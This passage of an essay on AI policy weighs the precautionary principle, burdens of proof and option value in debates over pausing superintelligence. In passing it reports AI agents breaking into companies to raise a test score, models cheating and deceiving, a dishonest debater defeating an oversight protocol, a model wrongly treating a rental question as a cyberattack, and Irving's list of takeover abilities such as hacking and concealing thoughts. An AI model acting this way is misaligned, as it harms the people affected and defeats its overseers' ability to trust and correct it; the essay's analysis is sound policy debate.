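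PauseAI's demand for a "guarantee" is stricter than Sachs's standard, because he rejects any rule that requires zero risk. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also includes a margin of safety. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and sets the limit low on the grounds that a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

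### What would end the prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says that this is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Which of them is right depends on whether anyone could ever meet those conditions.

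The Statement does not specify who would judge the evidence or what test they would apply, whereas a drug company knows which agency will judge its application and roughly what trials the agency will want. The omission is understandable in a sentence written for thousands of people to sign, but legislators who wanted to enact it would have to specify both.

They would first have to decide how safe is safe enough. If "safely" means a risk of extinction by 2100 below 1 in 100, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament meets the condition, but the median AI expert's does not. If it means below 1 in 1,000, neither does. The treaty's drafters reject a 10% risk but do not name an acceptable figure. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

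Under this wording, scientists must also predict what developers will do. An engineer might be convinced that one laboratory's safety method works but doubt that a careless competitor would use it. She could then endorse the method without agreeing that development "will be done safely".

The draft treaty has the most detailed answer to the question of evidence. It suggests that governments might lift the halt after researchers have spent years solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also calls for an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and the halt could last for decades.

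This evidence may never be enough. The condition's proponents expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so a good record with weaker systems would not show whether those problems can be solved. A drug company can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions, but there may be no similarly limited way to test a superintelligence. Researchers might get around this with a theory that predicts how alignment methods behave in more capable systems. Without such a theory, a strict reading of the condition amounts to a permanent ban.

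Under the treaty, governments rather than scientists would judge the evidence. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both countries would have military and commercial reasons to find the evidence convincing or unconvincing. A scientific panel might be more independent, although many of the people who know most about these systems work for the companies that build them. Public support is easier to measure. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A later poll could ask whether people think that time has come.

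### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance. If a government must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, it cannot permit an activity, prohibit it or choose anything in between, since each of these might do so. For example, requiring many years of testing before approving a medicine protects patients from a harmful drug, but if the drug works, some patients die waiting for it. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people look at one danger and overlook the others. They also tend to notice a loss more than a benefit they never received.

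His argument carries over easily to AI. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but nobody could prove that a worldwide prohibition is safe either, since it might delay cures or leave the field to a secret project. The treaty's drafters concede that their plan gives up benefits, imposes costs on industry and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates larger openings.

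Sachs replies that a law does not have to apply the principle to everything. Legislators can weigh the alternatives when they decide which activities need a licence, and a licensing law can let a developer show that a product's benefits exceed its risks. Drug licensing imposes delays, but it has not paralysed medicine. This answers the charge of paralysis, but campaigners must still explain why developers should have to prove that superintelligence is safe when nobody has to prove that prohibiting it is safe. They cannot do so by appealing to "better safe than sorry", because their opponents can make the same appeal against prohibition.

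### Choosing the least bad worst case

*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, offers one possible account of when precaution is justified. It begins with the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road, Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In these cases, people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options, and are considering realistic outcomes rather than merely imagined threats.

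AI seems to meet the condition that the probabilities are unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts even helps the campaigners here, because a government that rejects the forecasts can't calculate expected losses and needs a rule that works without them. But a campaigner who quotes a 10% risk of extinction can't easily also claim that nobody knows the probability.

It is much more doubtful that people care little about the extra gains. Several signatories of the Statement hold that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and solve practical problems without superintelligence. If they are right, people would give up little under a prohibition. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence might save a great many lives, and someone with an incurable illness would hardly consider that minor. The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on how much of the benefit narrower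 systems can deliver.

Nearly everyone would find extinction or a permanent loss of control unacceptable, but a cautious option may not guarantee avoiding them. A six-month pause does not, since a catastrophe could follow in the seventh month, so its worst outcome is as bad as that of carrying on. Only a prohibition that reliably prevented superintelligence would have a better worst case, and it would also have to avoid causing some other intolerable outcome, such as a war over enforcement. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a lasting and effective ban better than it supports the modest delays that are easier to win.

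The condition about realism reopens much of the scientific dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful but denies that leading arguments show AI systems would want enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people. As a small illustration, he asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

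A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent will do. The OpenAI agents that broke into two companies in July 2026 harmed others in pursuit of a test score, but that is still far from seizing power over humanity. Thorstad finds a gap in the argument for catastrophe but does not show that catastrophe cannot happen. AI now counts as a realistic threat if the standard is a plausible mechanism and some supporting behaviour, but not if every step of the mechanism must be established. Many dangers that people discovered too late would also have failed the stricter standard.

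Later philosophers required the precautionary principle itself to account for the dangers that precautions create. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires consistency, meaning that no version of the principle may recommend a measure it would also forbid. Suppose a version says that a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to stop an activity. That version cannot support a ban on superintelligence if the ban also has a plausible route to catastrophe, for example through a secret military project. Campaigners could switch to a version that demands stronger evidence, but they would then need stronger evidence for the danger of superintelligence than for the danger of the ban. Steel also requires efficiency, which means choosing the less costly of the measures that pass the consistency test. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols limits her principle to catastrophes and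 rules out precautions that create new threats of catastrophe. These restrictions answer Sunstein by making people consider the dangers of a precaution as well as the dangers it is meant to prevent, but they also make the principle harder to use without a good deal of evidence.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a single precautionary rule is not worth looking for. It rejects Gardiner's claim that his rule captures people's intuitions about the main cases, and recommends a collection of precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, that cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger.

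In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, without changing the probabilities themselves. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. A 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe then counts as 94%, and a 3% chance of catastrophe counts as almost 6%. At the superforecasters' median, the illustrative delay in the previous section saves barely more lives than it loses. With Buchak's weights, it saves about twice as many as it loses. Good outcomes still count, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the danger.

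### Minimax regret

Another rule needs only a range of probabilities. Regret, in this technical sense, is the difference between the result of the option someone chose and the result of the best option, given how the world turned out to be. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If w(c, s) is the welfare that option c produces in state of the world s, and d stands for any available option, the rule chooses the c that minimises

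max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)].

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a doctor who can either monitor a patient or give an aggressive treatment that removes the disease but has side effects. Let welfare be 1 for a monitored patient who turns out healthy, 0 for a monitored patient who turns out ill, and U for any treated patient. Treatment is better if the probability of illness is above 1 − U. Suppose U is 0.8, which makes the threshold 20%, and the doctor knows only that the probability is between 5% and 45%. Monitoring could be worse than treatment by up to 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, while treatment could be worse than monitoring by up to 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The doctor should choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, which is treatment. With two options like these, this rule is equivalent to checking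 whether the midpoint of the range, here 25%, is above the threshold.

The same method settles a case that the expected-loss formula left open. Suppose the evidence shows only that the risk of extinction from AI is between 0.01% and 10%. The illustrative delay removes a tenth of the risk and causes 3 million deaths. If the risk is 10%, the delay would save 80 million expected lives, so refusing it has a regret of 77 million lives. If the risk is 0.01%, the delay would save only 80,000, so adopting it has a regret of 2.92 million. The rule favours the delay by a wide margin.

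That result depends on which possibilities the government considers. If the delay might raise the risk by a tenth, then at a 10% risk it would add 80 million expected deaths to the 3 million. The largest regret from delaying would be 83 million, and the rule would reject the delay. The rule takes no account of how likely that bad result is, so the decision depends on whether the government includes it among the possibilities, and sceptics and campaigners can be expected to argue about that.

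Dominitz and Manski let the decision-maker give each possible state a weight between 0 and 1, according to how far it belongs among the states worth considering. In their analysis, minimax regret behaves sensibly with such weights, but maximin often does not, because giving more weight to a state in which an option is best can make maximin reject that option. They also allow a "none of the above" state for surprises nobody has thought of. In their framework, precaution makes sense when one option is much more exposed to unpleasant surprises than the other. Building superintelligence looks like that kind of option, because nothing like it has ever existed. But campaigners who use this argument should admit that nobody has ever policed a worldwide ban on a branch of computer research either.

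### Inductive risk

Scientists, like governments, face a version of the burden of proof whenever they decide that the evidence for a claim is good enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

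The standard of proof can vary greatly with the consequences of error. Let a be the harm from accepting a false claim and b the harm from rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim has the lower expected harm if its probability is above a/(a + b). Suppose that wrongly calling an AI system safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. A scientist should then accept "this system is safe" only if its probability is above 99%, but should accept "this system is unsafe" if its probability is above 1%.

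A scientist who tells the public that a system is unsafe, but means there is a 2% chance that it is, will mislead almost everyone. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that one finding informs many decisions, so a scientist cannot choose one standard of evidence that suits them all. Evidence that is enough to approve a batch of vaccine for animals may not be enough to approve it for children.

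Rudner had already considered this reply and thought it only moved the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that 2% is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence means accepting a further claim about it. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), gave Rudner's side a better argument. She showed that scientists make choices that risk error long before they have anything to report. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving it out makes it more likely that a real danger will be missed. AI researchers face such choices when they decide whether a model's false statement counts as deception or as a simple error, and the percentage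 they finally report depends on what they decide.

In her later work, Douglas holds that the consequences of error may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never replace evidence. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may therefore count a doubtful case as deception because missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm, but not because a higher total would help the campaign for a pause.

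These views allow a campaigning scientist to do different things. Under Rudner's, she may announce that AI is dangerous on fairly weak evidence, as long as she has also weighed the harm a false alarm would do. Under Jeffrey's, she may say as a scientist that she puts the risk at 5% and then call for a prohibition as a citizen, but she may not present the prohibition as a scientific finding. Douglas would let her apply a cautious standard inside her research, and it helps if she says so, because a reader more worried about lost cures can then correct for it. Jeffrey's division of labour is the easiest for the public to check, but it is hardest to follow where the probabilities are least reliable, and Hinton calls the numbers for AI wild guesses. In that situation a scientist might do better to describe what the experiments found and which outcomes she cannot rule out.

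The disagreement also affects the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires scientific consensus on safety. On Jeffrey's view, scientists could agree that the risk is 0.1% but could not, as scientists, agree that superintelligence is safe, because that requires deciding whether 0.1% is acceptable. On Rudner's view, they could agree that it is safe, but their consensus would include a shared judgement about how much risk is worth taking. On either view, evidence alone cannot satisfy the consensus requirement. The separate requirement of public support partly compensates for this, provided the public learns what level of risk it is being asked to accept.

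### Freedom and consent

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting the burden of proof on developers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeals to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Reasonable people reject the belief that AI may cause extinction, so the people who want restrictions have to justify them, and until they do, developers may carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle most strictly to burdensome measures, and think that less burdensome ones, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification.

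Even the Rio Declaration would be illegitimate if any reasonable dissent could block a restriction, because the declaration lets governments act while scientists still disagree. A more plausible requirement is that governments give reasons people could accept without first taking a side in the controversy. A government might meet this requirement by reporting that half the experts it asked cannot rule out a disaster, but it could not do so by asserting that superintelligence will kill us all.

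Campaigners answer that the developers are the ones imposing something on others. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity ..." Reasonable people also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, yet they will suffer with everyone else if the developers are wrong. A liberal state normally restricts people who endanger others without their consent, including drunk drivers who deny that they are dangerous. But the danger of superintelligence is not as well established as that of drunk driving, so the comparison does not settle the dispute over whether the government must first justify using force or the developers must first justify imposing risk.

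Buchak argues that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should take a gamble on their behalf only if everyone with a reasonable attitude to risk would favour it. She developed the rule for people who will live with climate change, but it also fits the billions of people whom AI companies have never consulted. It gives the campaigners a reason to hold the gamble on superintelligence to a stricter standard than the ordinary business risks that investors choose for themselves. The rule works less well for people who are dying now, because a delay could be fatal for them and their worst outcome may be much the same whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

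Those patients would not have consented to a prohibition, just as the rest of humanity has not consented to the race. If a policy needed everyone's consent, a government could choose neither the prohibition nor the race. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* therefore bases precaution on what contemporary societies want to avoid, rather than on a moral rule that everyone has to accept. The Statement's demand for public support fits that approach. Meeting that demand would give a prohibition democratic backing, but a liberal would still ask what the majority owes to the people who voted against it and lost a treatment they were waiting for.

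## Whether waiting for evidence is safe

A government that cannot settle who bears the burden of proof may decide to wait for better evidence. Whether this is safe depends on what developers do in the meantime. If they also wait, researchers can study the danger before anyone is exposed to it. If they keep building more capable systems, the danger may grow faster than the knowledge, and proof may come only when a disaster happens. The advice to wait for evidence can therefore mean either that legislators should hold off on regulating developers or that developers should stop building more capable systems.

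People who recommend either kind of waiting hope to know more later, but they disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo. Economists worked out the logic of such choices in the 1970s while thinking about forests and motorways.

### Keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner who replaces every unknown with its average value will approve such a road too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. This method ignores the possibility that the planner will know more in a few years. The planner could still fell the forest then, but could not bring it back if it were already gone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same result for developing natural land. The benefit of keeping the choice open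 until more is known is called option value, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Suppose the owner waits for one period and finds out whether it does. Clearing the forest is then worth 140 in total either way, while keeping it is worth 320 if the information is there and 60 if it isn't. The owner therefore keeps the forest only if it contains the information. An owner who had to decide at the start would have to make the same choice in both cases.

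Waiting has option value only if the decision is uncertain and hard to reverse, and the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime. This value varies widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay.

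Option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explained this in *Quasi-Option Value* to a critic who had taken the first claim to mean that waiting is always right. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible act. Irreversibility counts against acting now, but the planner still has to weigh it against what would be lost by delaying.

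### An illustrative calculation

The same reasoning fits a decision to build a powerful AI system. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that building the system now gains 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, with a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Building now is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting lowers the gain to 90, because some of the benefits come too late. If the system is unsafe, research during the wait reveals this with probability s, and nobody builds it, which counts as 0. If the research reveals nothing, the developers go ahead. Waiting is then worth

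0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × (1 − s) × 1,000 = 35.5 + 50s.

This is more than 45 only if s is above 19%, because the option value is 50s and the delay loses 9.5 on average. If people can learn nothing from the research, s is zero and the delay brings a loss with no benefit, even though the possible disaster is just as irreversible as before. The argument for waiting therefore depends on what people would learn during the delay.

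Finding no danger during a wait is only weak evidence of safety when s, the chance that the wait would reveal a real danger, is low. If s is 19%, finding nothing lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.1%, so developers who then go ahead still take most of the original risk. If s is 80%, it lowers the risk to about 1%.

False alarms and long delays both weaken the case for waiting. If the research also wrongly identifies one safe system in ten as dangerous, waiting is worthwhile only when s is above 36%. If the delay uses up more than about 53 of the 100 points of benefit, waiting isn't worthwhile even with a perfect test.

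The result also depends on the initial risk. People have a third choice, never building the system, which is worth 0.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Waiting is the best of the three if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79.1 + 10s | 99% |
| 5% | 45 | 35.5 + 50s | 19% |
| 10% | −10 | −19 + 100s | 19% |
| 50% | −450 | −455 + 500s | 91% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should build now unless the research is almost infallible. At 10%, building now loses on average, so the research matters only for deciding whether to build later. At 50%, no one should build even after waiting unless the research would catch more than nine in ten unsafe systems. Option value matters most for people with middling estimates. People who are very worried have enough reason to stop without it, but they need much better evidence before agreeing to start again.

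In practice, researchers might also be able to fix the dangers they find. If they could fix every one, so that the repaired system gained 90, the threshold would fall from 19% to 17% at a 5% risk and from 91% to 83% at a 50% risk.

### Fires without alarms

Campaigners who want developers to stop before the evidence is conclusive often doubt that any warning will be clear enough. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make everyone realize at once that it is time to act. He started from a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who were alone reported it, but few did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful more because it lets people leave without looking foolish than because it is evidence of fire.

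He expected nothing similar for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Experts might still call it decades away shortly before someone built it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew a powered airplane two years later.

The part of this argument about embarrassment is dated. By late 2026, company chiefs and more than a thousand of their employees had said publicly that AI development might have to slow down, so people who agree with them need not feel foolish. But these statements, if they count as an alarm, have not produced agreement that development should stop. Some of the people who made them still think it should continue, and they are looking at much the same evidence as the people who want to stop.

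*Stop AI Now*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, compares AI development to a runaway train and borrows Yoshua Bengio's image of a race into fog that may hide a cliff. The essay concedes that there may be no cliff, but argues that if there is one, the driver will see it too late to stop unless the train is already going very slowly. It adds that people in the field have repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improves.

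The most prominent recent version of the argument comes from Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved. He does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now and warns against letting urgent discussions drift into those debates.

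An open debate does not make its two sides equally likely to be right, so 50% is a doubtful way to express ignorance. But Irving also describes how the disaster could happen. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, he thinks an AI system would need four abilities to kill everyone: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for it; concealing its thoughts; and planning with other agents. He considers these very close to what companies deliberately train for. This is some evidence that future systems will be able to do great harm, though not that they will try to.

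Models already cheat on tasks and deceive people in small ways. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said he sees no strong reason to expect such models to turn good once they can do something worse. On this view, the absence of a catastrophe so far mostly shows that models have been too weak to cause one.

One unsettled debate shows why Irving doesn't expect a quick answer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had suggested that companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, so models would not learn to take over the world, which would take longer. Irving replied that a plan can run for years while each of its steps takes less than a week, and a model that is good at short tasks and at correcting its own mistakes might complete those steps one after another. Nobody can settle this by studying a model that can't yet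 do the individual steps.

For someone with Irving's estimate of a 50% risk, pausing is better than building now, even if s is close to zero because the disputes will stay open until it is too late. At that risk, building now loses 450 in the illustrative calculation, and a pause avoids that loss even if nobody learns anything. The difficulty comes later, when people have to decide whether to resume. Researchers would have to learn a great deal during the pause before Irving would be willing to end it.

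### What the time would teach

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible project. People can sometimes learn without starting it, as when biologists study medicinal plants in an uncut forest. In other cases they have to do some of the project first, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out if there is enough oil. Wanting to know more is then a reason to begin, and the strength of that reason depends on how much of the project has to go ahead before people learn anything from it.

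Dario Amodei objected to the 2023 call for a pause because he thought the models were then too weak to be worth studying. In his view, developers had to build stronger models before a delay could teach researchers much about controlling them. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that developers have now built such models. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

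Two developments persuaded him that companies should slow down now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. This recursive self-improvement could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which he takes as a warning about what more capable agents with similar faults could do. Faster progress leaves less time to wait for evidence. The break-in makes the danger look more likely and gives researchers a real failure to examine.

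Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei wants governments to require its competitors to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. He adds that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI.

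The field's history gives his point about 2023 some support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did its theoretical work before anyone had capable models to examine, and the institute evidently did not learn enough from theory alone.

But it is hard to say when a developer following this reasoning would ever stop, because the next model will nearly always be more informative than the current one. An oil company can drill one well without developing the whole coast, whereas a sufficiently capable model could do harm while researchers were still studying it. Amodei's advice works if models become worth studying well before they become dangerous. In 2023 nobody could be sure of that, and the people who wanted to stop then were partly worried that developers would find out by building a dangerous model.

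Irving doubts that researchers can learn as much from present models as Amodei hopes. He told 80,000 Hours that they had this disagreement at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expects an abrupt change somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence, and all the data comes from before that change.

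Irving illustrated the worry with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks, and it was fairly good at both. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote very racist poems. The interviewer objected that today's far more capable models would surely apply what they learned from answering questions to writing poems. Irving agreed that models may generalise better as they improve, but didn't think anyone should rely on this as heavily as the companies do. He said a current Claude model had recently mistaken a question about his rental contract for a cyberattack. These are anecdotes, and the poetry case is old, but they show that good behaviour in one area does not guarantee good behaviour in another.

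Companies plan to rely partly on AI systems to supervise stronger AI systems, for instance by having two models debate a question in front of a human judge. Irving described an experiment in which people stood in for the models and debated physics problems. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The researchers, led by Beth Barnes, had quickly found and fixed several other weaknesses in the method, but they could not fix this one, and Irving says nobody has a good solution yet. People can learn about such problems before there is a superintelligence to test, but in this case the solution is taking much longer to find than the problem did.

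Irving would therefore supplement work on the strongest models with small experiments that imitate a difficulty expected later, and with mathematical models of how a superintelligence might behave. His research organisation, Resolution, does both. He admits that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that the companies' supervision methods would keep working. If theory progresses at all, that makes a short wait less attractive and a long one more attractive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

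Nobody has measured s, and estimates of it may be as subjective as estimates of the risk, but s is somewhat easier to check than the risk. Researchers can study a weaker model, write down what they expect to go wrong in the next one, and see how often they are right. A good record would strengthen Amodei's case for using the time to study current models, but it wouldn't cover the jump to superintelligence that Irving fears.

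### What delay destroys

Delay can also do permanent damage. In its discussion of climate change, the OECD points out that money spent on controlling emissions may be impossible to recover, but that damage to the climate may also be irreversible if governments wait. A decision about AI has a similar structure, since a pause in development could mean deaths from diseases that AI might have helped treat.

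Bostrom's work on timing centres on this consideration. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to shoot is safe. In his models, giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best launch date even earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to the warning that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

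That reply uses "everyone dies" in two senses. Without superintelligence, the people now alive die one by one and others replace them, while extinction would kill them all at once and leave nobody. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of existing people, for whom the difference is smaller. A reader who also cares about their descendants, or about humanity continuing, has a reason to favor waiting longer than his models recommend.

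In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver could save five minutes by jumping the gap, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. But the family loses only five minutes by waiting, while Bostrom's patient dies. If one passenger were having a heart attack, the choice would be harder, though the others might still refuse to risk their lives.

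Which comparison fits better depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If existing or slightly better systems can do much of that, a pause on the most powerful ones resembles the taxi's five minutes. Bostrom accepts that the best date to launch superintelligence could be as much as fifty years later if people had another way to live much longer. The likelihood of such treatments therefore deserves more attention than it gets in either comparison.

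### Whether a pause would ever end

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would be permanent in practice. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) attributes progress in AI to steadily cheaper computing power and rapidly growing investment. wolajacy argues that investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Once a pause broke that momentum, investors would be hard to win back, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little investment. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and thinks that humanity may never get a better chance to develop it.

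It is plausible that investors who lose a great deal of money in a pause would want a higher return before they try again, and that engineers would find other work. But this does not show that superintelligence would never be built. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep getting cheaper without the investment boom, so an AI system that was too expensive to train after a crash would later become affordable, and people would still have the same reason to want it. A pause followed by a slump might delay superintelligence by decades, which would be a serious loss for people alive today, without preventing it permanently.

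Katja Grace, who is known for surveys of AI researchers, had rejected the fear of a permanent stop twenty days earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks humanity is unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters expect. She compares the worry to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She suggests that people who insist on building now, so that their successors cannot decline to, are treating themselves as much better able to act than those successors.

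Grace also holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would mostly just slow things down. Her point about restarting doesn't fully support these claims. If a pause lets careless developers take the lead, it raises the risk of the disaster she fears. Her comparison of stakes also depends on how likely the disaster is. At a 1% risk, the illustrative calculation favours building now, even though the loss is ten times the gain. If the loss were a hundred times the gain, building now would have a negative value even at 1%, and Grace presumably has a ratio like that in mind when she calls the stakes of overregulation minuscule.

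Irreversibility comes in degrees, as the OECD notes about forests. Cleared farmland may grow back into woodland that looks like the original but lacks some of its species. An AI industry that restarted after twenty years might be as capable as today's, but patients it could have saved would have died in the meantime. Human extinction would be permanent. This asymmetry favours caution, and the result from Henry and from Arrow and Fisher suggests that irreversibility strengthens the case against building now in proportion to what people could learn by waiting.

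### Slowing down and stopping

The result from Henry and from Arrow and Fisher is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a road. Later economists found that it holds less widely when people choose how much to build and the benefits do not rise in proportion to the amount built. AI development can be slowed as well as halted, so the case for slowing it by some amount needs its own argument about what a slower pace would achieve.

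In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals would slow AI development too little. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand and has no idea where the edge is. In Häggström's view, the driver needs to stop, but Amodei's September essay amounts to a proposal to slow down to about 50 km/h. After Amodei made more specific proposals in November, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure.

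Whether slowing helps such a driver depends on how far he can see. With ordinary brakes and a second to react, a car stops in about 64 metres from 90 km/h and about 26 metres from 50. Slowing to 50 therefore saves a driver who can see 30 metres ahead, but one who can see only as far as his hand still goes over the edge, just a little later. Häggström's story describes the second case. Amodei assumes something closer to the first, since he expects research on current models to show what is wrong before the models become too dangerous. Irving is closer to Häggström, because he claims that no present data covers superintelligence. Asked when to slow down, he answered "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right moment in the past.

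Stopping protects the driver from the canyon only while he stays where he is, and he might have a passenger who needs a hospital. To move on safely, he would have to get out and look for the edge on foot, which is roughly what Irving wants theorists to do. If nobody can find the edge that way, he must either stay there for good or eventually drive on with nearly the same risk. An AI company's position is more complicated, because stopping would not stop its competitors. Irving thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, although he guesses that fewer than ten people in the world could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed to it.

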